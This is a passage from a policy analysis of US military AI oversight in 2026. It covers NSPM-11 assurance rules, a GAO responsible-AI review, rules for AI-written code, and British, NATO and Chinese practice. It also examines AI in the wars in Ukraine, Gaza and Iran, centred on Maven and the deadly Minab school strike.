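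The assurance pillar also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement became more urgent for the Pentagon after its dispute with Anthropic, but it also has a safety benefit. If a supplier changes a model without telling anyone, earlier test results may no longer apply. The rule gives the government a chance to retest the model before approving a change, though it could approve one without testing.

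Trump's order binds officials, and a board under the defense secretary presumably cannot waive an instruction from the president. But the order lets agencies decide what counts as rigorous, and it names no outside office to judge their work. It calls for a plan that should include a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money. Agencies must also submit standard testing methods within 120 days. The Pentagon's contribution comes through the director of the National Security Agency, whose main expertise is in security rather than in testing whether targeting systems work. Reviewers will decide what to publish, so outsiders may never see the methods.

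Trump set much firmer limits on another kind of exception. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head may keep such a company for an important mission, but the exception can last no more than a year, and the agency head must report it in writing to two White House officials within 30 days. The Barrier Removal Board could work under the same limits without slowing down noticeably.

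The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* credits the memorandum with treating speed and safeguards as joint requirements. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The text supports the Council's reading of what Trump asked for. Whether agencies treat speed and safeguards as equal depends on the policies they write, and the Pentagon had monthly measures of speed before it had a standard method for testing AI models.

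Trump also told Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. The press does not seem to have reported a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have revised the directive without announcing it. Congress should know which, because the Pentagon has to brief it within 30 days of any change.

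The revision could tighten or loosen the rules. Trump wants it to follow all four pillars, which include rigorous testing and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." A yearly review would help the directive keep up with the technology, but it would also give officials a regular opportunity to weaken it.

### GAO's October 2026 review

GAO's review of responsible AI is the best public evidence of how these rules work inside programmes. Auditors worked on it from September 2024 to October 2026. They surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the services, two intelligence agencies and two combatant commands, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

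| Question | Answers from ten officials |
|---|---|
| Had the team identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Did the project's requirements align with the responsible AI tenets? | Four said they did not |
| Would anyone monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |

The four teams that had found no operational risks are more worrying than the six that had found some, because every AI system that troops use has some operational risk, and a team that reports none may not have looked. Some of the four teams' projects were at an early stage, though, so there may have been little to find yet.

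The answers about requirements suggest that the problem starts before testing. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the four officials said no requirement for their project matched the tenets, which is slightly stronger than NPR's account. Testers measure a system against its requirements, so if those mention neither monitoring nor a way to switch the system off, it can pass every test without either.

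Officials also said that the Marine Corps could not get responsible AI tools on classified networks, where it does much of its most sensitive work, and that the Air Force could not see enough of the data and algorithms inside suppliers' proprietary models. More staff would help with the Marines' problem, but the Air Force would need better contracts.

Nine of the ten organisations had set up an oversight body in their guidance or begun to, but only seven had taken steps to define oversight activities. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* also mentions inconsistent interpretations of the responsible AI guidance, which the working council could have helped resolve.

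The survey's sample was small, and GAO did not draw it at random. Even with a random sample, an answer that three of the ten officials gave could hold for anywhere from about 7% to 65% of projects, at 95% confidence. The total number of AI uses is also uncertain, because officials thought their count of 378 was probably too low.

The survey's other limit is that officials answered it between 12 June and 14 August 2025, while the working council was not meeting and about five months before Hegseth issued his strategy. Although GAO updated its project summaries with information up to March 2026, the survey answers cannot show the strategy's effects. They do show that the gaps existed before the Pentagon decided to go faster.

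A 2023 memo authorised ten responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but seven were still vacant in February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill them while their office was reorganising. GAO had earlier recommended that the Pentagon assign responsibility and set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce. That recommendation was still open in May 2026, so the Pentagon may not know how many of its people could do responsible AI work.

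The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. KJZZ reported that it had done neither by 22 October, eight days after GAO published the review, and did not answer NPR's question about when it would. Eight days is too short to prove anything, but the vacancies date from 2023. On 21 September, three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote of their "growing concern" that officials were putting faster adoption ahead of effective governance.

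### A stricter rule for AI-written code

The Pentagon did adopt one clear new check in the same months, the software instruction that treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve safety-critical changes. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed the instruction on 31 August 2026, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

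AI-written code has to go through the same or similar review and security testing as code that people write. MeriTalk reports that this includes automated tests written by AI. Checking the tests is sensible because if a model gets a requirement wrong, the same mistake can appear in both the code and the test that checks it. The Mark 14 torpedo's depth control and the depth recorder at Newport shared an error in much the same way, so for years their agreement seemed to confirm that the torpedo ran at the right depth.

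The development team remains fully accountable for the code, including any faults an AI tool introduces. Teams must keep a record of the models they use, which would also help investigators after a failure. For proprietary software, teams may use only AI services that the department has authorised and whose use auditors can monitor.

The rule was probably easier to adopt than a rule for targeting software, because programmers already review each other's work and can read what the AI has written. Its weak point is the time review takes. If a person can review 300 lines of code an hour and an AI tool produces 6,000 lines a day, the team needs 20 hours of review for each day's output. A reviewer with eight hours would have to skim or postpone most of it. MeriTalk's account also doesn't mention any requirement that the reviewer come from outside the team.

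The instruction belongs to a programme for faster software, and Davies's office describes AI as a "force multiplier". The instruction is evidence that the Pentagon can adopt a safety rule even while trying to speed up, at least if the rule fits the way people already work. But because the instruction is policy, the Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive it.

| American measure | Binding | Funded and staffed | Independent of the programme | Able to stop fielding | Continued after fielding |
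|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles, 2020 | Only for autonomous weapons | No | No | Only through Directive 3000.09 | No |
| Responsible AI tenets, 2021 | No | Three of ten posts | No | No | Recommended |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Yes, unless waived | Not publicly known | Partly | Yes | Yes, on paper |
| Operational test office | Yes, for major programmes | About half its former staff | Yes | It can delay testing and full production | In some cases |
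| Assurance under NSPM-11, 2026 | Yes, but with few details | Depends partly on Congress | No outside judge | No power named | Yes, in general terms |
| Software instruction, 2026 | Yes, unless waived | Not publicly known | Not required, in MeriTalk's account | It can keep code out | Through records and audits |

No measure passes all five tests. The test office comes closest on independence, and it is also the one that lost the most staff.

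### Britain and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence issued its main AI rules, JSP 936, in November 2024. They cover all kinds of AI in defence, including software that only advises a person, such as the targeting aids that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Each main part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Teams must assess each project's ethical and safety risks, keep evidence throughout its life and refer the riskiest projects to more senior officials.

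JSP 936 is ahead of the American tenets because it is binding within the UK Ministry of Defence and still applies after a system is fielded. It is weaker on independence, since the senior officer for the army's AI works for the army. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is a useful progress report, but the responsible officers wrote it about their own work, so it does not replace an outside audit like GAO's.

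Britain does have a more independent safety body, the Defence Safety Authority. In September 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An inquiry blamed a careless safety assessment, among other failures. In response, the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010, and in 2015 made it part of the wider Defence Safety Authority. The authority can stop activities it considers unsafe, but its main concern is accidents, such as a drone falling on a village. If a drone flies properly but attacks the wrong vehicle, that is mostly a matter for the weapons review and the chain of command.

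NATO adopted six principles for AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. A year later it created a review board to help members apply them. The board's first task was to develop a certification standard for responsible AI, which NATO hoped to have by the end of 2023. In their revised strategy of July 2024, the allies still called for an alliance-wide testing system.

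NATO can buy AI much faster than its members can agree on how to certify it. In 2025 it bought a version of Maven from the American company Palantir for its operational headquarters, six months after setting out the requirement. NATO called the purchase one of the quickest in its history. NATO owns few weapons, so each member decides whether its own systems meet the principles, and no member has to stop using a system that does not.

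### What outsiders know about China

China has published more about how other countries should limit military AI than about how it tests its own. In a position paper of December 2021, the Chinese government called for weapons to remain under human control. The paper doesn't describe any procedure that Chinese programmes must follow. China later proposed a ban that would not cover most autonomous weapons.

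China has binding rules for testing military equipment in general, including new regulations that Xi Jinping approved and that took effect in February 2022. Official summaries describe trials of a weapon's performance, then trials in realistic combat conditions, then assessment in service, roughly the order the Pentagon follows. The summaries do not cover how to test software that learns, and the Chinese government has not published figures for staff, refusals or waivers.

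There is some reason to doubt that the testing has been independent. China's Equipment Development Department, which manages major weapon purchases, also had a testing bureau. Li Shangfu, who led the department from 2017 to 2022 and then became defence minister, lost his post in 2023, and the Communist Party expelled him for corruption in 2024. The charges did not concern AI. But if companies could bribe the officials who bought weapons, outsiders have no grounds to assume that bribes did not affect test results too.

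Chinese officers and defence scholars have also expressed doubts about military AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews dozens of their Chinese-language articles. The writers worried about poor data, vulnerable networks, inadequate testing and AI that commanders could not trust. In July 2025 *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, published a warning that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately.

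These articles are good evidence that Chinese experts know about the risks, but much weaker evidence of what the armed forces do. A writer who complains about poor testing may want stricter rules, or may only want a larger budget for a laboratory. Editors also decide which complaints to publish. Even a military that knows about a danger can fail to fix it, as the American record on torpedoes and nuclear missiles shows.

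China would score "not publicly known" on nearly all of the five tests, which does not mean it would fail them. A Chinese test centre could be large, independent and able to reject weapons without any foreigner knowing. The Pentagon's record looks worse partly because its auditors publish their findings. But secrecy also makes it easier for each side to assume the worst. A Chinese planner can read that seven of ten responsible AI posts at the Pentagon were empty, while an American planner has no comparable figure for Beijing and can only guess.

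## What recent wars have done to AI safeguards

The Pentagon wrote most of its AI rules in peacetime, and war could either strengthen or weaken them. It may expose failures and force militaries to adopt better checks, as it eventually did with the Mark 14 torpedo. Or it may make waivers routine, because commanders who skip a check to meet an urgent need usually see nothing go wrong and keep skipping it.

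The first hypothesis predicts that a serious failure will lead to an inquiry, agreement on the cause, and a check backed by staff and authority. The second predicts that armies will relax their checks early in a war and leave them relaxed even after a failure. Both can be tested against the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, although armies keep most of the records secret.

### Ukraine: drones that finish the attack

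The radio link between an attack drone and its pilot is weakest at the end of the flight, because jammers are often near the targets and hills and trees block the signal to a low-flying drone. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. Software then tracks the marked object from frame to frame and steers the drone into it, even if the pilot loses the video feed.

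Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs fewer than two drones per hit instead of about seven. These rates don't come from controlled trials, so they may overstate the software's effect, but an army short of soldiers would find even half that gain hard to refuse.

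A simple tracker follows a patch of pixels without identifying what it shows, so smoke or a passing vehicle can pull it onto the wrong object. Better trackers recognise a type of vehicle and can find a target again after losing sight of it. Software that searches for targets by itself is a fairly short step from there. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could already do this. The claim is hard to check because wreckage shows which computer a drone carried but not how it chose its target.

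Ukraine's defence ministry approves a drone model before buying it in bulk, and has simplified the procedure since the 2022 invasion. Units can also buy drones themselves or receive them from volunteers, so some equipment reaches the front with little central testing. Fixes are also informal. A crew sends the manufacturer a video of a failed attack, engineers change the software, and the crew tries again. This does monitor drones after fielding, but it catches only the faults that crews notice and care about.

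Ukraine gives units points for hits they can prove on video, and units exchange the points for more drones. Checking the footage discourages false claims. But a unit earns no points for reporting that its software locked on to a civilian van, and a drone that has lost its link may not send back footage of what it hit.

As a party to Additional Protocol I, Ukraine must review new weapons, but it has published little about how it reviews software updates. Neither Ukraine nor Russia seems to have held a public inquiry into a wrongful strike by an AI-guided drone. UN investigators concluded in 2025 that Russian drone attacks on civilians around Kherson amounted to crimes against humanity. The pilots could see the people they were attacking, so a person at the controls is not always a safeguard. Such attacks also make it harder for outsiders to recognise a software error.

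### Gaza: the claims about Lavender

The best-known claims about AI in Gaza come from an April 2024 article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him about Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

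According to the officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand early in the war and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then approved it for wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were there by mistake. Checking a target's sex would not have saved a man the system had scored wrongly. One officer spending 20 seconds on each person could have approved the entire list in about 206 hours.

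A sample of several hundred is enough to estimate an error rate to within a few percentage points, but only for the list that staff sampled. The officers said the army changed the score at which a person became a target, and a lower threshold adds weaker matches. The estimate also depends on how the army defined a militant.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The *Guardian* later reported on a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence commander described using machine learning to find unknown members of armed groups. The lecture weakens the denial, but it doesn't confirm the error rate or the 20-second reviews. Those figures still rest on the anonymous officers' accounts, and nobody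 has published documents that could confirm or refute them.

The Israeli military has not published an evaluation of Lavender or announced an inquiry into it. The clearest change in its rules loosened the limits on civilian harm. The *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they remained lawful. Microsoft, a supplier, imposed one restriction in September 2025, when it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after reports that the unit stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. That restriction concerned surveillance, not the choice of targets.

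### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The American military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 340 a day, according to a White House count cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The military relied heavily on Maven, which had grown far beyond its original purpose of finding objects in drone footage.

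Palantir, which supplies Maven, has built it into a platform that combines more than 150 data sources. It marks possible targets on a map, ranks them and proposes a weapon for each. Klare reports that it has included Anthropic's Claude since late 2024 and can produce a new target list within minutes of a strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), said in March that humans would "always make final decisions" on what to shoot.

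Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who led the agency that then oversaw Maven, told a Palantir conference that the software could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). The same article describes an Army unit in which about 20 people reportedly matched the output of a 2,000-person team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If an officer spends one minute on each recommendation, reviewing 1,000 an hour would take 17 officers working without a break.

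Speed matters because it multiplies errors already in the data. Suppose a force strikes N targets, a share q of them have become civilian sites since analysts last looked, and checks catch a share d of those. The expected number of wrong strikes is

N × q × (1 − d)

In a hypothetical case where 1% of proposed targets are wrong and checks catch half of those errors, 100 targets lead to an average of 0.5 wrong strikes, and 1,000 targets lead to five. To bring the average back to 0.5, the checks would have to catch 95% of the errors. A force that handles ten times as many targets must therefore miss only a tenth as large a share of the errors to keep the number of wrong strikes the same, and it usually has less time for each check.

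### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Satellite images show a fence separating it from the base by 2016, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch.

Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) describes two missiles, while Iranian accounts describe at least three. Video and fragments fit a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country known to use that missile in this war, as Just Security points out. The US government had given no death toll when Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) appeared in March. Other counts differ:

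| Who gives the figure | Total dead | Children or students |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, March | Not given | 150 |
| Iranian officials, March | At least 175 | Most of the dead |
| Iranian state media, as quoted by CNN | 182 | 168 |
| Prosecutor in Minab | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars, a British group that records civilian deaths | 157 named, possibly up to 168 | 123 named |

The Airwars count is the most useful because the group published each victim's name and age. The 34 adults on its list include 26 school staff and five parents, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026). The prosecutor's count in Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* is almost the same. That article also gives 168 as the total number of dead, whereas state media gave it as the number of children alone. Somebody may have mistaken the total for the number of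 children, which would explain the highest figure. By every full count, the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The New York Times (2026) reported that by 11 March a preliminary military investigation had found that Centcom officers created the coordinates from outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which still labelled the school as a military target.

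Each numbered site in the American target database has one agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. For the school, this was probably either the DIA or Centcom's own intelligence staff, according to a person familiar with the process cited in *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a *Washington Post* report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Later reports describe several occasions when someone could have corrected the entry.

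In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the main target database. Before the war, analysts updated mobile and more threatening targets first, so fixed sites such as the school came last. The platform for preparing targets displayed alerts that old entries needed rechecking. Three people told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed these alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Harici, a Turkish outlet relaying the CNN report, adds that putting a target on the strike list required a senior officer's approval.

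If these accounts are right, the check worked as designed and commanders overrode it. As with the waivers discussed so far, officers set aside a safety requirement because they were in a hurry, although this requirement applied to a target rather than to the fielding of a system.

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that this left too little time to finalise targets. With Maven, staff could do in minutes much of the work of preparing a list of proposed targets, which had once taken hours.

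### What nobody has established about AI's part

Staff entered the school into Maven under its old label, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day. That does not show that Maven's AI caused the error. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be at fault and that the strike probably reflected human error. In September, officials involved in the investigation said that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven's AI and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent information.

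The two statements can both be true. People left the wrong label in the database, and other people may then have trusted software that nobody had told to look for such errors. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. But all the accounts from inside the investigation are anonymous, and several questions remain open:

- whether Maven's ranking moved the school up the list, or planners would have chosen it for the first day anyway
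- whether Claude processed any information about the site
- whether the bypassed alerts appeared in Maven or only in another system, and whether the staff who trusted Maven ever saw them
- whether officers without Maven would have checked the site more carefully, or would have struck it later with the same old data

The US military made a very similar mistake 27 years before Minab, without a language model or an automated target list, which is a good reason not to assume that AI was decisive. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were spread thin.

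AI might even have prevented the strike. An image recogniser could compare satellite pictures from different years and flag a new wall or a playground. A source told CNN that a separate surveillance tool did pick up changes at the Minab site, but the finding never reached the main database (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Better image recognition would have helped only if someone had been responsible for acting on what it found.

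### The unpublished inquiry

Within a week, the first two stages of the military's usual damage assessment indicated that the United States had hit the school. In March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Centcom and promised to share the truth "when we have it". The general submitted a report to Centcom in April.

The inquiry then stalled. In July, Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reported that nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. His sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. They also said Centcom had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, so only a handful of officers could see it. Commanders still attacking Iran therefore could not use it to avoid the same mistake.

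A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The official said the delay after April came from a need to look further, because the failures went back years and involved many people. Such an inquiry may well need time, but a commander can tell other units to recheck old entries long before anyone has decided who was at fault.

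Two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account of the Minab school strike in July. In September a UN fact-finding mission reported that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the Pentagon's report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December.

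### What changed after the strike

The only specific new check on target data to become public came from the supplier, Palantir. After the strike, it added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature had already caught some anomalies.

This could be a valuable correction, because software can recheck thousands of entries without getting tired. But nobody has published how many errors it misses, and no known rule requires an officer to stop when it flags a target. Commanders who bypassed the old alerts could bypass the new ones too. The feature may also encourage staff to assume that Maven would detect outdated data, as some at Centcom reportedly did before Minab.

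Maven's position in the Pentagon became more secure. On 9 March, nine days after the strike, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg told Pentagon leaders in a letter that Maven would become a program of record, an established programme with long-term funding, by the end of September, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Because the letter came so soon after the strike, it probably reflected earlier planning rather than a judgment of Maven's performance. Formal status could help testers, since an established programme is easier to oversee than an experiment.

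Feinberg's letter also moved oversight of Maven from Whitworth's satellite imagery agency to the chief digital and AI officer. That officer reports to the under secretary in charge of the Barrier Removal Board.

Use of Maven kept growing. *Tom's Hardware* reported more than 20,000 active users in March, and a Pentagon official put the number above 100,000 in September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The two counts may define a user differently. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. With a single system, an analyst's note is less likely to sit in a database that nobody else reads. But an error in that system reaches everyone who uses it, and fewer independent sources remain that might contradict it.

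Congress's deadline for assessing major AI systems, including Maven, comes 22 months after the strike. Whitworth said that by June 2026 Maven would start sending commanders intelligence that "no human hands" had helped produce or distribute (quoted in SoylentNews, 2026). If this went ahead, it removed one of the points where a person might notice an error.

Legislators mostly responded to a different danger. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to stop autonomous weapons from killing without human authorisation. It would not have prevented the Minab strike, because people had approved that target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) addressed the problem more directly by calling for a congressional hearing on how the military verifies targets and what part AI plays.

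### The civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon had once created a programme that might have caught the error. On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military mistook an aid worker for a terrorist. Officials at first called the strike a success. Journalists traced the aid worker's movements and interviewed his colleagues, and the Pentagon admitted its mistake 19 days after the attack.

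In August 2022 Lloyd Austin, then the defense secretary, approved a plan to put specialists in civilian harm into the commands that choose targets. They would map where civilians live and work, estimate how many people might be present and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. The plan also led to a central office for research and training, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress wrote into law that December. A military study of casualties in Afghanistan had recommended some similar measures in 2010, so the Kabul strike forced the change, which shows that the deaths of foreign civilians can sometimes do so.

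The change did not last. Under Hegseth, the Pentagon cut the civilian-harm teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, reported in March 2026 that Hegseth had also shut the central office, even though Congress had written it into law.

No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the specialists out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory, so nobody needed an exception to skip one. Measured against the five tests, the programme had funding and staff for a while but no power to stop a strike. It is uncertain whether a review would have saved the school. Anyone who looked at recent images would almost certainly have seen the playground, but one person could not have examined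 1,000 targets, and even ten people would have had 100 each.

### Comparing the two hypotheses

| War | What AI did | What went wrong | Public inquiry | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Steered drones in the last part of an attack | Jamming; trackers can lock on to the wrong object | None known into AI errors | Simpler approval and quick, informal corrections |
| Gaza | Scored people as suspected militants, according to officers; the military denies this | A reported 10% error rate and 20-second reviews | None known into Lavender | Looser limits on civilian deaths |
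| Iran | Combined data and ranked targets | A strike on a school, based on old data; AI's part is not established | UN report published; Pentagon report withheld | A new data check by the supplier |

Neither hypothesis fits all of this evidence. The war in Ukraine has forced quick improvements, but mainly against jamming, which makes crews lose their drones. In Gaza, the Israeli military relaxed its limits at the very start of the war, as the second hypothesis predicts. The bypassed alerts in Iran also fit the second hypothesis, while Palantir's new check gives some support to the first.

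Whether armies fix a fault seems to depend more on the kind of fault than on whether they are at war. Armies at war fix faults that lose them equipment, battles or their own soldiers much faster than faults that mainly harm other people. If this is right, drones in 2027 will resist jamming better but won't be noticeably better at telling a civilian van from an army truck, unless someone outside the unit measures how well they do it.

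War also wasn't the only cause of the weak checks in Iran, because officials had made some of the cuts in peacetime. Hegseth halved the test office nine months before the attack, and the cuts to the civilian-harm teams also came before it. It is still too early to rule out a stronger response to the Minab school strike. The Navy took 21 months after Pearl Harbor to correct the Mark 14 torpedo, and by the end of November only nine months had passed since the strike.

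### Why Minab has forced so little

The cause is unclear, so each organisation can point to another's mistake. The DIA's entry was old, Centcom's commanders reportedly ignored alerts, the civilian-harm team had almost no staff, and some officers may have trusted Maven too much. The Navy faced similar uncertainty after the *Thresher* sank and tightened everything that might have contributed. The Pentagon could do the same without settling how much AI was to blame. It could connect the databases, require a second signature before anyone bypasses an alert, and make civilian-harm reviews compulsory for old entries.

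Secrecy keeps others from demanding safeguards. Congress cannot easily write a rule against a failure the Pentagon has not described, and testers cannot design a trial to catch it. Another command that uses Maven may have the same fault in its target list.

The victims' families also have little power over the government that killed their children. By contrast, after the 1999 embassy bombing, the CIA dismissed an officer, and the United States paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the victims. In April 2024 Israeli strikes killed seven World Central Kitchen charity workers, including citizens of Britain, Australia, Poland and the United States, and the Israeli military dismissed two officers within four days. The families in Minab have no government to speak for them in Washington, because theirs is at war with the United States. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said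 in October that Iran would sue in several foreign countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran to pursue legal case over US strike on Minab school*, but a foreign court has little power to change how Centcom chooses targets.

American victims get more access, but not necessarily better answers. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at a port in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that in November the Army briefed at least three of the families in person, and a survivor complained to Congress that commanders had ignored warnings. The Army's heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages concluded that it had made "every effort" to protect the soldiers. The visible parts recommended no discipline and offered little on how to prevent another attack like it, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent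 deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

American voters can still put pressure on the Pentagon on behalf of people who have no vote. According to Tiền Phong's *Nỗ lực luận tội đi vào ngõ cụt* (2026), a Vietnamese article based on Reuters, anger at the Iran war helped the Democrats win Congress in November, and they have promised to investigate Hegseth if he is still in office next year. From January, the chairs of the committees that asked for the Minab report and didn't get it will be able to subpoena it.
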